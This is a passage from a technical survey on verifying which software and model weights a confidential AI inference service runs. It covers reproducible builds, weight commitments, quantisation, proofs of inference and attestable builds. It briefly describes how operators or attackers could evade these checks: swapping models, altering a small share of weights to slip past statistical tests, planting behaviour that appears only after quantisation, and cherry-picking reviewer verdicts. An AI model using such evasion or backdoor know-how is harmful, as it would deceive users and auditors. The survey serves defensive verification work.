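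He concludes that the same list of versions always produces the same image, but his test can't establish that. Two package lists can agree while the files differ, and the job doesn't require the engine's own compiled code to match. If the variable data is confined to the debugging sections, removing them during the build might produce identical files, but the test doesn't show this. He doesn't publish how long the builds take. The test is still useful because it identifies a specific obstacle in a recent version, vLLM 0.20.1.

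The image for Confer, a confidential AI service, comes closer to a whole stack because it combines Ubuntu 24.04, Nvidia's drivers and vLLM. *Confer Image*, openinertia's copy of the project, describes the image as fully reproducible with Nix and mkosi. The copy includes build instructions but no record of an outside rebuild. An image can be reproducible in this sense even if it installs prebuilt wheels and driver packages with fixed hashes. In that case, a matching rebuild would not show that vLLM's compiled parts were built from its source code.

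*OpenPcc* found that none of six earlier designs for confidential inference, including Apple's and Google's, lets an outsider rebuild the running software and check its measurement bit for bit. Its comparison table nevertheless rates the builds of three academic prototypes as fully reproducible, because it treats open-source prototypes as reproducible by construction. This reasoning is weak, since Wilde and colleagues found mismatches among open-source TEE projects. The table also rates *OpenPcc* as fully reproducible, although its machine runs Nvidia's driver and CUDA 13.2, which outsiders can't compile. The paper's evaluation measures speed and doesn't test rebuilds.

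For SGLang, the first problem may be finding the right source. NVIDIA's *Model Early Access Builds* lists a July 2026 SGLang build for the model GLM-5.2. It contains fixes that developers had proposed to the SGLang project but that were not yet in any SGLang release. NVIDIA published this build only as a container image. An auditor who compiled the nearest official release would get a different program, even if nobody had tampered with the image. To repeat the build, the auditor would need the exact list of patches.

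### Container images

The recipe for a container image, usually called a Dockerfile, can make the image unreproducible by packing a reproducible program together with files that change between builds. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 public code repositories and could build an image from 1,123. He built each image twice with the same tools, and only 30 pairs (2.7%) were identical. Setting the recorded times to that of the last source change produced another 209 matches, but the other 884 pairs (78.7%) still differed.

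Much of the remaining variation came from habits that developers could change. Of the differing images that Solarin inspected, 43% contained different system logs, 37% different caches or databases, and 20% different compiled files. For example, the Dockerfile for llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to another inference engine, starts from Nvidia's CUDA image and leaves behind package lists, manual pages and downloaded Python files. A few extra options in the Dockerfile would remove them.

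The sample covers all kinds of software, so it doesn't give a rate for serving engines. The test was also lenient, because both builds ran on the same platform.

A correctly rebuilt image can appear not to match the published one if the auditor compares the wrong hashes. Red Hat (2026) publishes reproducible images through Project Hummingbird, and its instructions use image IDs for the comparison, which depend on the uncompressed contents. A registry, the server that distributes images, identifies them by a digest of the compressed contents. Two programs can compress the same file differently, so the digests may differ even when the IDs agree. Measured deployment files normally contain the digest, so an auditor can use it to download the published image and then compare that image's ID with the rebuilt image's ID.

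### GPU code that appears after launch

Rebuilding the image doesn't reproduce code that the service writes for itself once it is running. Serving engines can use a PyTorch feature called torch.compile, which speeds up a model in four steps:

1. It runs the model on sample input and records the operations.
2. It combines operations and writes new source code for them in Triton, a language for GPU programs.
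3. The Triton compiler translates that code into PTX, an intermediate language that Nvidia designed.
4. Nvidia's closed tools turn the PTX into machine code for the particular GPU.

The result depends on the model, the input size, the software versions, the settings and the GPU. TensorRT, Nvidia's tool for speeding up models, can also time several versions of an operation on the GPU and keep the fastest, so two runs on the same machine may choose different versions.

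An auditor can still rely on a measurement that covers the compilers and all their inputs, but must then trust the compilers, including the closed-source tools in the last step, to translate correctly.

Caches can undermine this approach. Compilation slows down a restart, so engines may save compiled GPU programs to disk and load them next time. If that disk is outside the measurement and the operator can write to it, the operator can replace a saved program. To prevent this, the cache has to stay in protected memory, or measured software has to check its hash before loading it.

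A safer method is to compile the GPU programs before release and put them in the image. A build log on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shows Nix doing this for a PyTorch extension, fixing each input by revision and hash before it compiles the GPU code. Techno Tim also compiles NCCL, FlashInfer and vLLM for the exact GPU in his machine, mainly for speed. Precompiling requires a separate build for each type of GPU, and the operator may lose optimisations that depend on the model or input size.

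### What the remedies cost

Pinning binaries by hash takes the least work at first. It guarantees that an auditor examines the same files that the server runs, but it doesn't connect those files to source code. Updates take more work. Under the procedure in NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a machine whose measurement has changed can't obtain its production keys until someone records and approves the new value. An operator with an urgent security patch has to complete that step quickly or leave the old version running.

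Nix ties software more closely to its source, except for the closed parts, but building with it can take hours. Most Nix users avoid compilation by downloading finished packages from a central cache, but that cache leaves out CUDA packages because of Nvidia's licence. Volunteers set up their own cache of about 150 gigabytes, which the forum post on Nix and AI called temporary and insecure. A community build farm has since taken over the work, according to Ecosyste.ms' *nixpkgs-cuda-ci*. An auditor who downloads from such a cache avoids the long build but trusts the cache's operators instead of checking the build. Small changes can also cause long rebuilds, because Nix names each result after its inputs. One developer warned that any change to the shared part of his PyTorch project would force users to rebuild every Python package.

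Some Nix users adapt PyTorch's prebuilt wheels instead of building PyTorch from source, which for an auditor is equivalent to pinning a binary. A forum contributor in *Pytorch with cuda support* considers this approach workable but less reliable than using packages that Nix builds itself.

Removing components from the image leaves less software to rebuild and audit. NVIDIA recommends that the guest image contain only what inference needs, such as the server, the attestation client and the GPU libraries, and that the operator disable remote login. Engineers then have fewer ways to investigate a fault on a live machine, so NVIDIA suggests separate approval for any emergency access. GPU software limits how much an operator can remove. Tinfoil kept Ubuntu as its base because this software needs the distribution's wide range of drivers and packages.

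Keeping builds reproducible takes ongoing work. When Red Hat adopted a new tool that splits images into layers for faster updates, its engineers had to fix several new causes of differences between builds.

### Why identical software can give different answers

Two servers with the same binary and the same weights can still answer the same prompt differently. This is partly deliberate, because a language model scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and services usually choose at random among the likely ones. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the token with the highest score or by fixing the random numbers, but some variation remains.

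The order in which a computer adds numbers can change a model's answer, because computers store a limited number of digits and round each result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and the score for "yes" is the sum of 1.00 and four terms of 0.004. If the machine adds the small terms to 1.00 one at a time, each sum of 1.004 rounds back to 1.00, so the final score is 1.00. If it adds the small terms together first, it gets 0.016, and the total of 1.016 rounds to 1.02. If "no" scores 1.01, the model answers "no" with the first order and "yes" with the second.

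Real GPUs keep more digits but add far more numbers, and some of their routines add partial results in whatever order parallel tasks finish. Batching has a similar effect because a serving engine processes many users' requests together, and its libraries divide the work differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt may share a batch with three others and, a minute later, with sixty, so its numbers go through a different sequence of roundings. These differences rarely change which token is chosen unless two tokens have almost equal scores. A changed token becomes part of the input for every later token, so the rest of the answer may diverge.

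The processor can also affect a network's output. In a PyTorch forum post, *Reproducibility and floating point arithmetics with(out) AVX512*, a user ran the same network on two computers and got 0.4804637 on one and 0.4804629 on the other. Only one computer had AVX-512, instructions that process more numbers at once. The results still differed after the user set both computers to use the same older instructions.

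Developers can reduce the variation with a PyTorch setting that uses deterministic routines where they exist and stops with an error where an operation has none. These routines are often slower, and the setting doesn't control how many requests share a batch. *RepDL* (2025) goes further by fixing the order of additions in operations such as matrix multiplication while still running them in parallel. It keeps PyTorch's names and parameters, so programmers can switch with few changes. But serving engines get much of their speed from specialised GPU programs such as flash-attn, and developers would need fixed-order versions of those too.

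The crudest remedy is to process one request at a time, but measurements in *OpenPcc* indicate that this would reduce a GPU's output by about 95% to 98%. Running Llama-3 8B on one H100, a single request ran at 88 tokens per second. With 64 requests in a batch, each ran at about 65 tokens per second for short prompts and 26 for long ones, or roughly 4,200 and 1,700 in total. Few operators would accept that loss, so an auditor who replays a prompt can't treat one different token as proof of a different model.

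## Tying the model weights to the measurement

Even if an auditor rebuilds every layer from the firmware to the serving engine and the result matches the server's measurement, the auditor doesn't know which model the server runs. The launch measurement doesn't include the weights, because the serving engine reads them from a disk after launch. An operator could therefore switch to a smaller model without changing the measurement.

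Loading the weights into memory before launch would include them in the measurement, but the firmware would then have to hash hundreds of gigabytes at every start. The machine would also need enough memory to hold the model before copying it to the GPU.

### Modelwrap

Tinfoil (2026) describes a more practical method, an open-source tool called Modelwrap. It works in three steps:

1. Modelwrap downloads one specific revision of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a fixed order. It packs them into a read-only disk image and builds a Merkle tree over the image. Tinfoil publishes the root hash as a commitment, a short value that nobody can later match to different data.
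2. Tinfoil puts the root hash in the server's measured configuration. The launch measurement then depends on the weights before the machine has read any of them.
3. When vLLM loads the model, dm-verity checks each block against the root hash, as it does for a system disk, so altered weights never reach the engine.

Tinfoil can use vLLM without changes, which saves auditors from having to review a modified engine.

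The tree is small compared with the model. A model with 400 GB of weights has 400,000,000,000 / 4,096 = 97,656,250 blocks, or about 98 million. With 128 hashes of 32 bytes to a block, each level of the tree has about 1/128 as many blocks as the level below it:

| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 97,656,250 | 400 GB |
| First level of hashes | 762,940 | 3.125 GB |
| Second level | 5,961 | 24.4 MB |
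| Third level | 47 | 193 kB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 kB |

The hashes take about 3.15 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights, which matches Tinfoil's measurements. The root hash is the hash of the top block. To check one block of weights, the kernel computes at most five hashes, one for the block and one for each level above it.

Tinfoil packaged a 183 GB model in 4 minutes 5 seconds and a 554 GB one in 13 minutes 25 seconds, so a 400 GB model would take nine or ten minutes. A publisher has to do this only once per model. The dm-verity checks also slow loading. With a fast disk and nothing already in memory, they made reading the files take about 80% longer. They don't affect speed after the engine has copied the model to the GPU.

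Modelwrap can't detect a change to the weights in memory, like the one Eclypsium made, so the user depends on the TEE and the GPU's confidential-computing mode to protect them there. The root hash also doesn't show what the engine does with the files. An engine may reduce the precision of the weights as it loads them, or combine them with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. The auditor therefore has to confirm from the measured configuration that the engine loads the model from this disk, and check which options it uses.

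Anyone can check the commitment to a public model by downloading the same revision, running Modelwrap and comparing root hashes. This is a reproducible build with the model files as its source.

### Quantisation as a build step

Modelwrap's packaging doesn't alter the weights, but many operators alter them beforehand by quantising the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. The model then needs less memory and usually runs faster. A developer may publish 16-bit weights while an operator serves a 4-bit version that someone else made. The root hash of the 4-bit files identifies what the server loads, but it doesn't connect those files to the developer's model.

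An auditor can treat quantisation like compilation, with the original weights as the source code and the quantised file as the binary. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often outsiders can repeat the conversion exactly for GGUF files, the format of llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on personal computers. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two without model weights, and chose one file from each of the rest. For each file, they checked whether a rebuilder could obtain four things:

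- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantiser
- the calibration data, which record how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text
- some record of the build environment, such as the compiler or type of processor

None of the 198 repositories had all four. This result depends partly on the test, because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could pass on its metadata alone. The researchers also searched the model cards that publishers write. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler or processor type. By a generous count, 148 repositories (75%) lacked only a record of the version and environment.

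A file with missing records may still be reproducible if a rebuilder can work out the missing details. Liu and Tsai tested this on eight files from four repositories by the same publisher, comparing the weights but not the metadata. The table shows how many files matched exactly on x86 processors, which most servers use, and on ARM processors:

| What the rebuilder used | Matches on x86 | Matches on ARM |
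|---|---|---|
| The model card and the files it points to | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the precision of each part of the model | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, with one compiler setting changed | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The model cards gave only the name of a standard mixture of precisions, such as Q4_K_M, although the publisher had changed the precision of some parts. A rebuilder can find the actual precisions in the header of the finished file.

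When the processor calculates a × b + c, the compiler setting determines whether it rounds after both the multiplication and the addition or only at the end. For example, with three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0 if the processor rounds twice, because 1.5129 becomes 1.51, and 0.0029 if it rounds once. The quantiser does many such calculations to choose a scale for each group of weights, so a tiny difference can change the numbers it stores.

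With default settings, the x86 and ARM computers produced different files for three of the four quantisation types the researchers compared. All four matched after they switched off the combined operation, which confirmed an earlier report to the llama.cpp project. Switching it off had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested, but llama.cpp doesn't do so by default.

The rebuilders had to use the publisher's own calibration file. When they recalculated one from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Quantising with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (arrays of weights). Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file and its hash, as well as the sample text.

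GGUF files are mainly for people who run models on their own computers, so these results don't show how many commercial services use conversions that outsiders can repeat. The rounding problem could affect any quantiser that uses floating-point arithmetic.

Liu and Tsai found that accepting a rebuilt file that only nearly matches would be risky. If a verifier allows for differences between build environments, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without exceeding the variation between honest builds. An edit aimed at the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, evaded Liu and Tsai's statistical tests entirely. Even an exact match gives no protection if an attacker prepared the original weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation.

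### What a signature on a model covers

OpenSSF's model-signing project, which builds on the signing system Sigstore, produces a signed list of hashes of a model's released files. Anyone who downloads the files can check that they are complete, unaltered and from the holder of the signing identity. The publisher chooses which files the signature covers, and may include the tokenizer and configuration as well as the weights.

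The developer's signature doesn't cover a version that another party quantises later. That party can sign its own file, but as Liu and Tsai point out, its signature shows who published the file, not whether it came from the developer's weights. Under a draft standard for recording a model's history, the record would list the hashes of the source weights, the quantised file and the quantisation tool. Users would still have to trust that the tool produced this file from those weights, unless somebody could repeat the conversion.

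The cloud company's software could also alter the disk after a signature check, so Tinfoil checks every read instead. An auditor can use both methods, since the signature links the original files to the developer and the root hash links the files to the running server.

### Commitments to secret weights

Outsiders can't recompute the root hash of weights they don't have, but they can notice when it changes. Suppose an evaluator tests a company's model in May on an attested server and publishes the root hash from that server's measured configuration. If a user's client finds the same root hash in October, the server is loading the weights the evaluator tested. The evaluator has to obtain the hash through attestation, because the company could otherwise supply the hash of a different model. The rest of the configuration matters too, since new hidden instructions can change the model's behaviour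 while the weights stay the same.

Such a commitment would have helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the UK AI Security Institute received as an early snapshot. Matching root hashes would have shown that the released model had the same weights as the snapshot. If the hashes had differed, outsiders could not have told whether the change was a small correction or a different model.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers themselves have reason to want it because it would help them detect insider tampering.

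A commitment to secret weights doesn't show how the company trained the model or whether the name on the website is accurate. A partial exception is a supposedly proprietary model that is an unaltered copy of an open one, since anyone can package the open model in the same way and get the same root hash. The operator can avoid a match by changing a single weight.

Modelwrap also works with an encrypted disk, so a company can keep its weights secret from the host.

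### Proofs of inference

All of these commitments reach the user through an attestation report, which an attacker may be able to forge. A cryptographic proof of inference does not rely on trusted hardware. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights and later proves that a model with those weights gives a particular output for a particular input. The client can check the proof without the weights or a GPU.

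Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose an operator claims that A × B = C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and C = [19 22; 43 50].

The client picks random numbers, such as r = (1, 2), and multiplies B by r to get (17, 23). Multiplying A by that result gives (63, 143), and so does C × r. If the operator had changed the 50 in C to 51, C × r would be (63, 145) and the client would notice. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check needs three million multiplications, while multiplying A by B the usual way needs a billion. A wrong answer can pass the check if the client picks an unlucky r, but this is extremely unlikely when the client draws from a very large set of numbers.

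A client of an AI service can't check the weights directly because it doesn't have them. In a modern proof system, the operator records every step of the computation and encodes the record so that one false step affects a large part of it. The operator then commits to the encoded record with a Merkle tree and opens a few positions. A hash of the commitment determines the positions, so the operator can't choose convenient ones.

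Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype of this kind. Its proofs also hide the weights. The team tested it on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give the results for one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores:

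| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, which covers about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed, 24 requests at a time | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proving speed, one request at a time | About 17 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

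FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve still takes almost four minutes to prove a batch of 24 requests.

According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the overhead figures are relative to the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. An engine processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but generates a reply one token at a time, so the overhead would be smaller relative to a long reply. It would still be too high for most operators to prove every request.

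An operator could instead prove a sample, since FlashProve works on requests after the service has answered them. If the operator had substituted another model for 1% of its replies, an auditor who picked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one substitution (1 − 0.99^300). Sampling helps only if genuine replies pass the check and substituted ones fail, which FlashProve can't yet guarantee.

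### What FlashProve leaves unproved

FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of the model, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers. The team compared 192 stored replies from a conventional engine with the integer model and, according to Ticong, none matched the integer model's highest-scoring token at every position. This is unsurprising. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, reports that the integer model and the 16-bit model disagreed on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times if the disagreements were independent. An honest operator would therefore have to serve the integer model or use a looser check.

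By default, each proof covers one token, the integer model's top choice after a sequence of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional check covers every token in a reply and lets the operator deviate from the top choice within set limits. Ticong notes that passing this check doesn't establish how the operator generated the text. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling. Solberg points out that if an operator cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

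The handling of prompts leaves a larger gap. According to Infobae, a client checks a proof using the commitment, the prompt and the reply. The proof therefore concerns the tokens the model received, but users see only the text they typed. Before the model runs, a service may add hidden instructions or search results to that text and drop older messages. It also wraps the text in a chat template and splits everything into tokens. A proof about the resulting tokens doesn't show that the service prepared them as it promised. A client who knows the template and tokenizer can repeat the preparation, but only if the operator reveals any hidden instructions.

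The proof also doesn't show what happens to the prompt afterwards. An operator could prove that the right model answered and still store every message, so a user who cares about privacy also needs attestation or some other check on the serving software.

The client must get the commitment from a party it trusts to identify the model, since an operator can make valid proofs for any weights it has committed to. The client must also trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound, and wrote a slow verifier in the same language. The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Infobae reports that the time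 an operator takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk that this version doesn't address.

Other systems fill some of these gaps but have drawbacks. Solberg's Sable proves a whole reply, including random sampling and the point where the reply stops. It proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, but the proof is 134.8 MiB and doesn't hide the weights, which would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits open models, and anyone with the weights can recompute its commitment, a plain Merkle root. The operator must serve Sable's integer version of the model, whose top choice matches the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions.

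Anchuri and colleagues check only part of the computation. Their system commits to the record of a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an earlier proof system, took 388 seconds to prove an entire inference with Llama-2-7B. However, their guarantee depends on the assumption that the internal values of different models can be told apart.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) extends the proof to prompt preparation. The operator commits to its tokenizer, templates and hidden instructions along with the weights, and each proof covers how the service combined these with the user's request, without revealing them. The system works with ordinary floating-point serving because it checks a random sample of the computation and allows for rounding. The paper is a single-author preprint, and one proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a GPU. Under the system's default thresholds,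 an operator could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass.

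## Checking builds that outsiders cannot repeat

Outsiders can't repeat a build if the source is secret. Even when the source is public, they may fail because the build needs a private signing key or because a compiler such as Nvidia's nvcc writes data into its output that changes from build to build. The fourth premise, that the reference value comes from the source, then needs other evidence. The build service can sign a record of its work, or the build can run inside a TEE that signs the result. If the company won't publish its source, a program in a TEE can test the code without showing it to anyone. All of these methods require outsiders to trust somebody instead of repeating the build.

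### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed statement of which source, inputs and build system produced a given file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework, defines a common format for it. For the container image of a serving engine, a SLSA statement would contain roughly the following:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | The image's name and SHA-256 digest |
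| Build definition | The repository and branch, the build instructions and the settings that the developer chose |
| Resolved dependencies | The exact source commit and the digests of other inputs, such as the base image |
| Builder | The identity of the build service, such as GitHub Actions |
| Run details | An identifier for this run, with its start and finish times |

An auditor checks the signature and compares the subject's digest with the one in the server's measured deployment file. The auditor also has to confirm that the builder is trustworthy and that the commit is the one the reviewers read. Otherwise an attacker could copy the repository, add a backdoor and obtain genuine provenance for that copy from the same build service. The list of dependencies may be incomplete, since no current SLSA level requires a complete one.

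An auditor cannot start a rebuild without knowing which source code to use, and provenance can identify it. For example, NVIDIA's early SGLang build for GLM-5.2 contained patches that were in no official release, and a provenance statement would give an auditor the exact commit to look for.

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable builds*, summarise what each SLSA level requires and which problem it addresses:

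| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance that shows how the developer built the package | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| 2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

A hardened service isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build instructions, so a developer can't use a malicious script to forge a statement. But an attacker who controls the service itself could replace a source file during compilation, as the SolarWinds attackers did, and then sign a statement that contains the correct commit and the digest of the doctored program. The signature would be genuine, and the auditor's checks would all succeed.

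An insider at the service could carry out this attack, and so could the cloud company whose machines the service rents. On GitHub, the same company often stores the source and runs the build. Provenance therefore proves only that the build service made a claim. Anyone who relies on it has to trust the service, its cloud company and everyone who can use the signing key. A public log of signatures, such as Sigstore's, can help a publisher notice a false statement after it has been signed.

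### Attestable builds

An attestable build runs inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the source to the output, so users don't have to trust the build service. Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that uses AWS Nitro Enclaves and GitHub's ordinary build system. A build goes through six steps:

1. A change to the source prompts the build service to start a new enclave from a public image. The values PCR0 to PCR2 identify this image.
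2. A small program in the enclave, the Enclave Client, starts a sandbox, a closed-off area for code that nobody has checked.
3. The sandbox downloads the repository, including the build instructions, and sends the commit hash to the Enclave Client. The Enclave Client accepts one such hash and refuses any later one.
4. The sandbox runs the build instructions and reports the hash of the finished file.
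5. The Enclave Client requests an attestation report that covers the PCR values, the commit hash and the hash of the file.
6. The build service publishes the file and the report, records the report in a public log and destroys the enclave.

The Enclave Client has to store the commit hash before the build begins. A build runs whatever code the repository contains, so a malicious script could otherwise replace the hash with that of a clean version. The script can still report a false hash for the finished file, but users would find the mismatch when they hash the file they received.

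A user can check the result without compiling anything, by comparing the file's hash with the one in the report, the commit with the one that reviewers read, and the PCR values with those of the public enclave image. For an inference service, the file might be the container image of the serving engine. The server's own measurement covers that image, and the build report links the image to a commit.

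The report doesn't show that the build instructions are trustworthy. A build script could publish a ready-made binary instead of compiling the source, and the report would correctly link that binary to the commit. But the script is part of the commit, where reviewers can find it. Hugenroth and colleagues apply this argument to XZ Utils, whose attacker hid part of the backdoor in a release archive. An attestable build of the archive would have forced the attacker to put that part in the repository, where somebody would still have had to notice it.

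Downloads are a weaker point. Hugenroth and colleagues call their builds hermetic because each enclave starts without leftovers from earlier builds, but the sandbox has internet access and their Rust projects download libraries during the build. The commit hash covers the instruction to download a library but not the file that arrives, unless the repository also contains the file's hash. An auditor should check that the repository contains a hash for every downloaded file. The design can also include a signed log of all network traffic, which would help later investigations.

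### How well attestable builds work

Hugenroth and colleagues built eleven projects three times in each configuration. Five were packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible, including the text editor NeoVim. The two largest were the Linux kernel and LLVM's Clang compiler, which they built without changing the source code or build scripts.

| Project | Ordinary server | Enclave | Enclave with a stricter sandbox |
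|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVim | 184.9 seconds | 167.3 seconds | 311.7 seconds |
| Clang | 54 minutes | 63 minutes | 79 minutes |
| All eleven, one after another | 1 hour 22 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |

The whole series took about 14% longer with the enclave and about 62% longer with the stricter sandbox, which intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system. These figures exclude enclave startup, which averaged 42 seconds, though a service could hide this delay by starting some enclaves in advance. Some small projects compiled faster in the enclave, probably because it keeps all its files in memory. Developers typically had to change fewer than ten lines of a project's build configuration.

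Clang and the kernel are large, so these results are encouraging for the lower layers of an inference stack. In the layers above, the varying data from nvcc wouldn't matter, because an attestable build doesn't have to give identical output each time. The build could also include signed parts, such as kernel modules. But the researchers did not build PyTorch, CUDA code or a serving engine. Memory might limit such builds, because the enclave for Clang had 64 GiB and one user's build of flash-attn exhausted 96 GB. Users would still have to trust nvcc, because the report shows only that the compiler ran, not that it translated the code correctly.

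The researchers then checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Their model gave the attacker control of the network and four possible goals: to alter the source, the finished file or the enclave image, or to pass off a copied repository as the original. For each goal, Tamarin found an attack when the user skipped the relevant check and proved that no attack exists in the model when the user performed it. The proofs assume that the TEE is sound and that nobody can tamper with the public log undetected. They cover the design but not the prototype's almost 5,000 lines of code, so a flaw that let a build script escape the sandbox could still defeat the system.

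The prototype also relies on AWS more than the design requires. In the design, the cloud company is a possible attacker, but with Nitro, AWS supplies the hardware, the software that isolates the enclave and the key that signs the report. A version for AMD or Intel processors would let users rely on the chip maker without also relying on the cloud company.

Hugenroth and colleagues suggest combining attestable and reproducible builds. Three attestable builders, one each on Intel, AMD and Arm chips, could run the same reproducible build. If they all produce the same file, a user is safe as long as at least one of the three TEEs is sound, even without knowing which. This doesn't work for software whose build output varies, such as vLLM's compiled parts.

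dstack's developers already use both methods, with a reproducible operating system and other components that they compile inside a TEE. An inference operator could sensibly divide its stack in the same way, because later measurements depend on the operating system and outsiders therefore most need to be able to rebuild that part.

In principle, an operator could also compile the serving engine in the same virtual machine that runs it. If the server's measurement covered the source and the compiler, users would not need a separate report from a build machine. But building PyTorch can take hours, and the server would have to repeat the build at every start unless it kept the result in storage checked by software that the measurement also covers.

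### Audits of undisclosed code

An attestable build also works with private source. Outsiders then receive the hash of the source but can't read the source, so they know that the server's program came from one particular set of files but not what those files contain. The workshop paper *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes testing the files inside a TEE and publishing only the results.

The design has two programs, a builder and an auditing program. The builder receives the private source and build settings, compiles the code and calculates the measurement that a server running it would have. The auditing program receives the same source and settings and runs tests on them, which could include a scan for insecure code, fuzzing (running the code on random inputs to find crashes), a review by a language model, or a check of a mathematical proof that the company supplies in secret.

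Each program obtains an attestation report that contains a hash of its results:

builder: H(h_S, h_C, m)
auditing program: H(h_S, h_C, h_X, T, V)

Here h_S is the hash of the source, h_C is the hash of the build settings, and m is the measurement of the compiled program. h_X is the hash of any extra secret material, such as the proof. T is the public test settings, and V is the public verdicts. The company sends the listed values to the customer, who hashes them and compares the result with the report.

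Suppose that the hashes are only four characters long and that a customer has these values:

| Source of the values | Source hash | Settings hash | Measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report from the live server | | | e41b | |
| Report from the builder | 7c02 | 19aa | e41b | |
| Report from the auditing program | 7c02 | 19aa | | No serious findings |

The server's measurement matches the one from the builder, so the server runs a program that came from source 7c02. The auditing program tested the same source with the same settings, so its verdict applies to the server. If the company had tested a clean version and deployed another, the source hashes would differ. The customer must also check all three signatures and confirm that the measurements of the builder and the auditing program match those of their public versions.

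The value of the verdict depends on the test. Imamura's prototype checks the syntax of a Python script and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for known insecure patterns such as hard-coded passwords. Bandit doesn't look for code that saves every prompt to a file, so a program that breaks its operator's privacy promise could pass. Taint analysis, which Imamura lists among the possible tests, is more relevant because it traces where confidential data can go. Passing a fuzzing test means only that no failure occurred during that run.

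The company also chooses which reports to show. If a language model reviewing the code misses a certain fault one time in ten, and the runs are independent, a company that repeats the review 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one clean verdict. Imamura advises customers to prescribe the test settings. That prevents the company from choosing an easy test, but it could still repeat a test that has a random element, so customers would also need a record of every run. The company could instead revise its code until the reviewer approves it, since the reviewer's instructions are public.

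The prototype covers only a small part of the design. It runs on Intel's SGX and produces a report that links the script's hash to the verdicts. It doesn't include the builder or a comparison with a running server. Imamura concludes that the approach is practical, but so far the prototype shows only that a TEE can sign a code scanner's output. The full chain would need much more engineering, although the calculations that link the reports are simple.

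Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the trusted hardware, as they do in FlashProve. Imamura considers them impractical here because proving a computation takes more resources the more complex it is, and a software build or a fuzzing run is very complex.

### Who checks the builder and the auditing program

A malicious build program could add a backdoor to clean source code and sign a report on the result, which would be Thompson's attack inside a TEE. A malicious auditing program could approve anything. Imamura therefore requires both programs to be open to inspection, either as source code with a reproducible build or as published binaries, while the company's own code stays secret.

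If the publisher releases only a binary, anyone can calculate its measurement, but few people could find a backdoor in a compiler by reading machine code, so users would have to trust whoever compiled it. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first builder image reproducible, starting from as little existing code as possible.

The prototypes still need work. Hugenroth and colleagues' enclave image is about 1.5 GB and includes GitHub's program for running builds, so reviewing all of it would be a large job. Imamura's prototype depends on Gramine, and Wilde and colleagues could reproduce Gramine's official measurement only with help from its developers.

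The chain of checks therefore has to end in a reproducible build, which the company couldn't offer for its own software. The method is still useful because the builder is public and can serve many companies. Volunteers could rebuild the builder once per version, and each company could use it to compile its secret or unreproducible programs as often as it likes.

The chain also depends on the hardware's signing keys, which an attacker with physical access may be able to extract. The equipment for one such attack, TEE.fail, costs less than $1,000, according to Imamura. A company that runs the builder on its own machines has physical access and a motive to forge reports. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host both programs. An attacker with one stolen key could forge a build report for any program, whereas deceiving users of a reproducible build would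 require making the independent rebuilders get the same false result.

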